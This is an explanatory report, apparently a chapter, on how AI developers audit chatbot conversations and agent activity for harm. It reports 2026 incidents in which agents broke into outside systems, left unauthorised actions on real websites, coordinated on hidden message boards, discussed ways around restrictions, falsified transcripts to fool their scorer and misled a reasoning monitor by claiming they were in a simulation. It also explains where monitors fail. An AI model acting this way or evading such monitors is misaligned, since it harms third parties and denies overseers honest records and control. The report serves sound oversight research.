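Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Staff can then see patterns that nobody would notice in a single conversation. In one case, a spam operation used many accounts to ask for search keywords on the same topic, and each request was harmless on its own.

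Anthropic also used Clio to look for failures in its safety classifiers. It compared the classifiers' flags with another model's ratings of 500,000 conversations. The classifiers had flagged 60 percent of conversations in a cluster of requests for extreme sexual and violent fiction, and 31 percent in a cluster of unrestricted role-play. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been acceptable, so these figures are only a rough guide to the classifiers' sensitivity.

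### Later audits

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions to leave out private details. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers, describes a similar tool that uses differential privacy to provide a mathematical guarantee. This technique adds random noise so that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit: removing a conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

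Urania uses noisy counts to choose keywords that are common in a cluster, then writes the cluster's summary from those keywords. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied it to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They did not look at any images or prompts. Their total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by no more than about 4 percent.

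The noise makes rare behaviour harder to see. In a simple version, a tool adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to each count. With an ε of 0.1, that is about 14 conversations, which hardly matters for a count of 10,000 but would obscure a count of ten. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. For recreational images, they kept only clusters that matched trends already known from the media, social media or company blogs. That suited their study of popular uses but would be a poor way to look for unknown harms.

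Research on formal guarantees has continued. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes another such method, compares it with five existing ones, including Urania.

Audits can also look for specific harms. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and measure how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A weaker model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" using written definitions. Clio then clustered the results.

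Counting a predefined harm does not require the cases to form a cluster, so this method can measure much rarer events. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases among them.

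The study's screening model kept almost 90 percent of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem and missed the rest. False alarms could matter more, because if the stronger model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent of conversations rated severe. In a validation test, over 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that figure does not measure how often it rates harmless conversations as severe. The privacy rules also prevented people from checking every flag.

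Outside researchers have also begun to use Clio. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) studied 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The team chose the questions, and Anthropic ran the tool and gave them 891 clusters with descriptions and statistics, but no conversations. They found friction, such as a misunderstanding or an error, in 49.7 percent of conversations.

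Shao and colleagues developed each question by comparing a model's answers with their own on ten public conversations. The model's answers matched theirs 56 percent of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until all ten matched. This is weak validation because they tested the final instructions on the same ten examples they had used to improve them. Even ten correct answers on new examples would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26 percent.

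### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains the most widely reported figures from an audit of this kind. OpenAI defined signs of mental distress in detail, reviewed the definitions with outside experts, and used a detection system to estimate how often those signs appeared in ChatGPT traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, assuming roughly 800 million weekly users.

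| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The message figure for suicide also uses a broader definition, which includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.

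OpenAI calls these estimates initial and says they may change materially as its methods improve. It warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the results because the conversations are so rare, and that detecting a useful share of them means accepting some false alarms. The announcement gives no sample size, error rate or range for any of the three estimates.

It is also unclear whether the 0.15 percent is the share of users that the system flagged or an estimate corrected for errors. Suppose it is the share flagged, and the system recognises 80 percent of the users who show signs of suicidal planning. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives very different answers for nearly identical systems:

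| Share of other users correctly left unflagged | True share of users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.5 million |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | 1.0 million |
| 100% | 0.19% | 1.5 million |

The number of people triples from the first row to the last, although the systems treat only 1 in 1,000 users differently. "Around a million" is therefore a safer reading of OpenAI's figure than "1.2 million", but it also depends on the assumed error rates.

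Most of these users were probably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, so measuring harm also requires knowing how often it responded badly. OpenAI estimates that its latest update cut the rate of inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but it does not give the starting rate for ordinary traffic. The rate could have fallen from 10 to 3.5 percent, or from 1 to 0.35 percent. OpenAI also reports that the new model responded suitably in 91 percent of test conversations, but it chose those conversations because they were difficult, so the remaining 9 percent is probably higher than the failure rate in real use.

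### Which conversations the audits leave out

Developers' own descriptions of their audits show that the samples cover only part of the traffic.

| Audit | What it sampled | Some of what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Free and Pro users of Claude.ai | Team, Enterprise and API customers; accounts with zero-retention agreements |
| Sharma and colleagues | Consumer conversations on Claude.ai | Conversations in which the user showed malicious intent |
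| Shao and colleagues | Free, Pro and Max users of Claude.ai | Claude Code and Cowork, which are agents; conversations that broke Anthropic's rules |
| Tucker-Ray and colleagues | Gemini conversations about images | Conversations that fitted none of the chosen categories; small clusters |

API customers connect Claude to their own software. Under a zero-retention agreement, an AI developer does not keep the customer's conversations, so it cannot sample them later. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but only authorised staff can see the results, so the company knows more than its published audits show.

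Some exclusions remove the conversations most likely to contain incidents. Before Anthropic passed the data to the Stanford team, it removed conversations that broke its rules. These made up fewer than 5 percent of the total, but that could still be up to about 13,000 conversations. The removal had little effect on the team's results because it was studying work, but it would invalidate a study of misuse. Leaving out agents also matters, because they can go beyond giving bad advice and delete files or break into a server.

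An audit also misses any chat that a user deleted and the company erased before drawing the sample, and these chats are probably not missing at random.

Other conversations never reach the developer. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, which Mistral developed but Microsoft hosts, so Microsoft receives the usage data. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, there may be thousands of small hosts, which are hard to sample randomly. An audit of ChatGPT or Claude is a poor substitute because people may use a private model for things they would not type into a commercial chatbot.

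### Harm that builds over weeks

Most of these audits treat each conversation as a separate case. Sharma and colleagues rated signs of dependence on Claude, but they say privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. A person can become dependent through dozens of short conversations that each look ordinary.

Random sampling almost never catches a problem that develops over many conversations. Suppose a man has 60 conversations with a chatbot over two months and gradually stops talking to his friends. If the audit samples 1 in every 1,000 conversations, there is a 6 percent chance that it includes any of his and a 0.2 percent chance that it includes two or more. Even with two, auditors cannot tell that they came from the same person if all identifying details have been removed.

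The consequences may also occur after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations. They treat their figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

Repeating the audit every month would not show whether the same people are affected each time. OpenAI's 0.15 percent could represent the same 1.2 million people every week, which would suggest a smaller group with long-lasting problems. It could also represent different people each week, or about 62 million over a year, which would suggest a far larger group with brief crises.

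Trends can also mislead if the sample changes over time. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they had to use conversations that users had chosen to rate, and they note that the kinds of people who give ratings may have changed.

A better design would sample accounts and follow each one for several months. A program could score each conversation, link the scores by account inside a secure system, and report only how many accounts had steadily worsening scores. The audit would need many accounts, because one person's conversations resemble each other. It would also need to keep sensitive data for longer, which is a drawback.

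### How much agent activity developers monitor

The same problem arises with agents within a single task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that earlier tests had not predicted, such as posting results on a public website after being told to post them only on the company's internal chat. In another case, each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

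OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user, so detection doesn't have to wait for a later audit. OpenAI then re-ran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. The result is encouraging, but the test used only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

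OpenAI also said it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. Without the number of sessions, nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. The statement covers only the restored use of this model. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

The announcement does not give the share of agent activity that OpenAI monitors or the time people take to review alerts. The clearest figure on coverage is still from *Deviant Machines*, which gives 20 percent for the runs behind two of OpenAI's reported cases. Review can be slow. Anthropic took about two months to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police. These individual cases do not show how much either company normally monitors.

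### The case for collecting less

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and finances, often because they do not want to tell another person. If users think someone may read their conversations, some may stop asking for help. Hackers may also try to steal stored transcripts, and governments may try to obtain them. These are good reasons to delete conversations quickly and let few people read them, even though auditors would then find fewer incidents.

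Limits on what an audit can analyse may also loosen over time. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's inability to analyse users by location as one of its protections. By 2026, the data Anthropic gave the Stanford team included 153 country clusters. Countries are large groups, so this reveals little about any individual, but the worry that monitoring will expand is reasonable.

One answer is to let vetted researchers ask questions without receiving transcripts, as the Stanford study did. Shao and colleagues could choose what to measure and publish their own conclusions, but they could not examine individual conversations or check how Anthropic had drawn the sample. Letting researchers read a small random set of real transcripts in a secure room would allow a much stronger check, but it would reduce users' privacy more.

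Another answer, suggested by Stein and colleagues, is for governments to ask companies for total use by sector and region. They point out that British payment companies already send aggregated data to the national statistics office, but warn that under a voluntary system, most of the data may come from the companies most willing to cooperate. Some researchers instead collect conversations from people who agree to share them. This respects privacy, but the volunteers may not be typical users. When Tamkin and colleagues examined WildChat, a public collection of this kind, they found a large number of requests to write prompts for an image generator.

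The easiest improvement is for developers to publish how many conversations they handled, how many were eligible for the audit, how many they sampled, and how often their classifier misses a known case. None of these figures reveals anything about a user. Developers may regard traffic figures as commercially sensitive, but they could publish the eligible share as a percentage and give the totals to a regulator.

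### One audit from start to finish

A reader can work out how much an audit covers from the developer's total traffic, the traffic the audit excludes and the sample size. Suppose a developer handles a billion conversations in a week. The audit excludes the 400 million that come from business customers, agents and zero-retention accounts, and randomly samples 1.5 million of the other 600 million. It therefore examines 0.15 percent of the week's traffic.

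In a hypothetical audit, a screening model keeps 90 percent of the relevant conversations, close to the figure Sharma and colleagues reported. A second model detects an assumed 80 percent of the incidents it receives. The combined sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent.

If the audit finds no incidents, the upper bound on the rate is

3 / (1,500,000 × 0.72) ≈ 2.8 per million

At the upper bound, the 600 million eligible conversations would contain about 1,700 incidents. The audit gives no upper bound for the 400 million conversations it excluded. If their incident rate were ten times the upper bound for eligible conversations, they would contain about 11,000 incidents.

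Suppose the audit finds 18 incidents and authorised staff confirm that all are real. With a sensitivity of 72 percent, the audit misses some incidents, so the sample probably contained about 25. Each sampled conversation represents 400 eligible ones, so the estimate is 10,000 incidents for the week. Chance variation alone gives a range of about 6,000 to 16,000, and errors in the estimated sensitivity would widen it.

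After a clean result, doubling the sample would lower the upper bound from 1,700 incidents to about 830, while raising the combined sensitivity to 90 percent without enlarging the sample would lower it to about 1,300. But neither change would provide information about the excluded traffic. If the developer spread the original 1.5 million reviews across all one billion conversations, a clean result would give an upper bound of about 2,800 incidents for the whole service. To do this, the developer would need permission from its business customers and would have to sample zero-retention conversations before they were deleted.

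Even this broader audit would have only about a 1 in 900 chance of flagging any particular incident. It could estimate how often a fairly common failure occurs, but it would almost certainly miss a single disastrous conversation.

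## Retrospective searches and outside discoveries in 2026

A developer that knows what to look for can search every transcript it has kept instead of auditing a sample. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic both began searching for cases in which their models had misused other organisations' computers without anyone noticing. They found several, and some of the evidence had been in storage for months. Outsiders also found cases that the companies had not announced.

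### The warnings before the breach

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. A timeline OpenAI published in August shows its staff had noticed parts of the problem more than six weeks earlier.

In May, some agents in training could not get files they needed for their tasks. They began leaving one another requests on an internal server meant only to supply software, and these notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed the forbidden internet access.

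On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents in a hacking test and saw that the agents were using a server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server crashed on 4 July. An alert on 5 July led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found another way onto the internet and another way to leave messages.

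OpenAI's monitors had therefore raised alerts 14 days and 6 days before the breach began. Responders repaired a compromised server, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The events passed detection but stopped at attribution, the next of the six filters that an event must pass to become a record.

Halting the test in June might not have prevented the breach. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access, so it may have learned to look for both, and blocking the old routes would not have undone that learning.

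Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and ended it two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* summarises what OpenAI told a security conference. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

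For four days, the victim had evidence of an attack but not of who carried it out, while OpenAI had the attackers' transcripts and did not know they were relevant.

### Anthropic's first search and the case it missed

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so there were three incidents.

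In these tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text on a practice machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three by the day after it started looking. The evidence had been easy to find for about three months, but nobody had searched for it. Random sampling would probably have missed it, since only six of the 141,006 runs were involved and a review of 1,000 random runs would have had a 4 percent chance of including any of them.

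The two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. An outside monitor therefore caught part of this incident, but only as malware, and there is no sign that anyone connected the package with an AI model until Anthropic told them.

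In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic said it had relied on AI agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

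The January transcript was apparently not among the 141,006 runs Anthropic searched, so reading those runs more carefully would not have found it. Outsiders could not have spotted the gap from the published figure, which gave the number of runs Anthropic had searched but not the number it should have searched. The error came to light only because METR's investigation required Anthropic to assemble the material again.

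In the January run, the model's repeated attempts to quit were also a warning sign, separate from the hacking itself. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description, in which the model accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. It went on to break into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text. An alarm for runs that repeatedly try to quit could have alerted someone in January.

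### What a search of 481 million transcripts can exclude

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents working for other agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

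This is good evidence that Anthropic's stored records do not contain many more break-ins as obvious as the first four, but weaker evidence about less obvious ones. The first scan set aside 98 percent of the transcripts, so it would have excluded any incident that left no recognisable sign of internet access. The search found all four known cases, but a search that misses half of all such cases could also have done so. Those four were also very similar, since they all came from hacking tests built by the same partner, with internet access left open by mistake.

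Anthropic's tests of its newer monitors on the known incidents give a more specific reason to doubt the second stage. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI case. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's search may have used different instructions, and it did find the PyPI case again, but any AI reviewer that reads the model's own account could make the same mistake.

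In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, reasoning that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew that claim in September after running experiments on the transcripts. In one, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received from other systems during the PyPI run, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

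The account of OpenAI's case changed in a similar way. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. METR's investigators later concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. Early disclosures can be reliable about who was affected but wrong about the cause, which matters for databases that classify incidents from early press reports. An editor would have filed Anthropic's cases under faulty deployment in July and under model faults in September.

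A search can also cover only what a company has kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that around 50,000 contractors had access to Claude through a setting that switched off some of its safety filters. The setting also switched off the logging of anything the filters would have flagged, so a count of flags for those 133 million exchanges would have been zero whatever the contractors had typed. Anthropic was later able to have another Claude model review what the contractors had written only because the raw transcripts survived.

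### Smaller incidents disclosed in October

A month after the wide search, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
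- using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's browsing tool

The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications belong to this group. Anthropic considers all of these much less serious than the break-ins and says the cases it has found so far had minimal effects.

According to a White House statement in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. That does not contradict its 9 September announcement, which ruled out only cases as severe as the four break-ins, not lesser incidents in the rest of the 481 million transcripts. Either the search missed the October cases or left them out as minor, or the transcripts did not cover all the places where Claude could act on the outside world.

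The severity threshold also let Anthropic decide what counted as minor. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can check its assessment only where an affected party has spoken. The State Department's account of the unprocessed visa applications, in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, supports that assessment. In The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, however, the Philadelphia police call the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

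### What outsiders found on public websites

On 4 September a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki. The agents had identified themselves as OpenAI's. They had been working on a web research task and used the wiki to share answers and discuss ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved.

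Reuters then reported, based on the work of six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites to communicate. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says the sites included a chemistry teacher's website, the personal sites of Polish technology workers and a university's link shortener. The agents had not hacked these sites, and their messages were more like spam. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* says the research lab Transluce separately recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's.

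Outsiders could make these discoveries because the agents had written on public pages and, at least on the wiki, had said where they came from. The evidence that the posts exist is therefore very strong. Authorship is harder to establish, because a person could sign a post as an OpenAI agent. OpenAI confirmed that its agents wrote the wiki posts, but the link to the attack on the Education Department is still an inference. Outsiders would have much more trouble finding agents that used a private channel or gave no name, so the eleven websites are best treated as a minimum.

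The 18,000 posts could count as one incident on one wiki, or as one incident for each agent that broke its instructions, but they should not be read as 18,000 incidents. OpenAI says the AI community has no clear standard for reporting events like these. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that the industry needs a way to detect agents that are communicating before it can disclose such events.

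OpenAI also told ITPro that it is reviewing its agents' activity in order of severity and has so far found nothing comparable to the Hugging Face breach. Starting with the worst cases is sensible because their victims most need to know. It also means that serious incidents come out first and minor ones follow over several months, so a chart of disclosures by date could show incidents becoming more frequent and milder even if the agents' behaviour had not changed.

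### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face breach, so the public got a much fuller account of it than of most AI incidents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

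OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Several of the questions that matter most for monitoring were outside the agreement:

- the message boards that agents had used in training since May
- the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else
- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern
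- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked

The report is therefore a detailed study of one event and says nothing about how common such events are.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack or retrieve data themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their findings.

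OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is good for reconstructing an attack but would exaggerate how many of the agents took part. After the recipients pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule, whether the agent had touched the message board.

To check how complete this larger set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 supports a figure above 95 percent at the usual confidence level only if at most one message has no match, so the true share could be a little lower. Most transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity, often because its machine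 had been reset. Allowing for this, the investigators estimated their coverage at a bit over 90 percent.

Some of the surviving records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, agents had made the record show a false command or result. All the examples were small, obvious experiments. The agents' reasoning indicated that they wanted to fool the program that scored their test, and they did not try to disguise this reasoning. Investigators could therefore read an agent's plan to falsify a record in the same transcript as the falsified record.

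The 7 percent is probably too low, because the classifier that counted these cases missed several that the investigators already knew about. The investigators found no sign of subtle or extensive falsification, but they acknowledged that the most successful falsification might be impossible to detect from a transcript. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained access to more of the company's systems between 13 and 19 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in a way that mattered by then, but could not rule it out.

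The greatest weakness may be in how the investigators read the evidence. Three people had six days to read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its summaries also tended to adopt the agent's point of view. When one agent submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Anthropic's monitor had failed in much the same way when it accepted the claim that the PyPI attack was taking place in a simulation.

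METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents on broader terms. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

### How long each discovery took

The dates in these accounts are precise enough to compute some of the delays.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to affected party | Public disclosure | Detection delay | Discovery to notice |
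|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 8–9 days | 0–1 day |
| Three intrusions (Anthropic) | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days |
| Fourth intrusion (Anthropic) | January | August or early September | By 9 September | 9 September | 6–8 months | Unknown |
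| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | 5–9 October | 9 October | 9–11 weeks | 1–3 weeks |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | Unknown | Late September | By 9 October | About 9 October | Unknown | Under 3 weeks |
| Posts on the German wiki (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September, by outsiders | Unknown | Unknown |

Press accounts of the delays differ slightly from these figures. The Philadelphia police described a two-month delay, but nearly 12 weeks passed between the tip and Anthropic's call. The Wall Street Journal reported a delay of roughly ten days for Hugging Face, but it was nine days by OpenAI's dates.

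In every row where both delays are known, detection took longer than notification, usually much longer. Anthropic took about three months or more to find the earliest of its first three incidents and three days to notify the victims.

As with late reports, the longest delays are missing, so the table probably makes detection look faster than it is. If an incident like the January one happened in September 2026 and took as long to find, it would come to light between March and May 2027. The wiki case also can't be included in an average of detection delays, because outsiders' published findings give it a public date but there is no date for when OpenAI first knew.

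### What test incidents imply for deployed systems

None of the incidents in the table came from a customer's ordinary use of a product. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four intrusions happened in hacking tests, and OpenAI's first message boards appeared in training. Anthropic's October cases came from its tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in another test, after the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The institute reported the test on 4 August.

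Companies found incidents where they looked, and the kinds of transcript that Anthropic listed for its wide search all came from its own testing and training. The absence of customer cases is therefore not evidence that customers' agents behave better.

There are good reasons to expect fewer break-ins by deployed systems than by models in tests. The tested models were told to hack something and ran without the filters that customers' versions have. Many of the tasks in OpenAI's test were also impossible, which led the agents to look for ways to cheat. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the first three incidents.

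But OpenAI's trouble started with tasks unrelated to hacking. The first agent in its timeline was trying to complete a spreadsheet in May and could not open some linked files. The agent that left the first request for help needed a protein database. Customers will also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and some will leave a network connection open by mistake. Newer models have improved, but not enough to dismiss the concern. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their rate in a real system could be lower.

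The rates in these incidents cannot be used to estimate rates among customers. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 came from a mixture of tests, and nobody has published how many of those runs had a working internet connection. The rate among runs that did could be far higher than 1 in 23,500. Over 90 percent of the 533 OpenAI agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, but they were reading one another's messages, so they did not act independently, like the agent swarm in an earlier example.

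The delays in discovery are more informative. In a test, the developer owns the network, keeps the transcript with the model's reasoning, and has no customer privacy to protect. Even so, break-ins went undiscovered for between eight days and eight months. Developers have less information when agents run for customers, particularly under zero-retention agreements. Filters on released models make up for this in hacking cases because they can flag an attempt immediately. They are less likely to catch an agent submitting the wrong form on a government website, since that can look like ordinary use. The official who receives the form may be the first to notice.

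## Measuring what a monitoring system misses

People who learn of enough incidents independently of a monitor can estimate its sensitivity by checking how many of those incidents it caught. Hospitals have been tested this way for decades, and the results suggest caution about any count that relies on filed reports.

### Checking hospital reports against medical records

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) randomly sampled 780 patients discharged from hospital in October 2008, all on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm. Physicians then reviewed the 420 flagged cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

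Investigators then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system contained the event. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Hospitals gave answers for 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 (14 percent). The systems had captured only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

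Administrators thought staff had not considered 62 percent of all events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 percent were kinds of events that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, so a hospital that set its priorities by counting reports would have focused too much on falls.

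The 14 percent estimate could be wrong in either direction. Hospitals answered about two years after the events and may have failed to find some reports, or withheld them for fear of lawsuits, which would make the estimate too low. But the physicians could find only documented harm, and undocumented harm probably produces even fewer reports, which could make it too high. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 10 to 18 percent.

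HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of the 266 events hospitals responded about, they had captured 94 (35 percent) and missed 49 percent. The status of the other 16 percent was unclear. Severe events were no more likely to be captured than temporary harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events, Limiting Information Needed* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

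The rise from 14 to at least 35 percent may mean that hospitals became better at finding harm, rather than that their staff reported more of it, because the later study also counted events captured by "other surveillance systems". Reviews of medical records flagged 54 percent of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 percent.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that hospitals had reported five. In one unreported event, a patient died after waiting five days for urgent surgery. Regulators therefore received mandatory reports of 5 of the 266 known events, or 2 percent, partly because the rules were narrow and partly because hospitals often did not follow them.

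Even obvious harm can go unreported. Nursing homes failed to report 43 percent of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay, according to a September 2025 finding in *Adverse Events*, HHS OIG's list of its studies.

### Looking for signs of harm

Reading every record in full takes a lot of work. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) tested a less laborious method in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*. Reviewers scan a patient's chart for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result or an order for an antidote, and investigate further only when they find one. A physician makes the final decision.

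The study compared three methods on the same 795 patients at three US hospitals. Together they found 393 harmful events.

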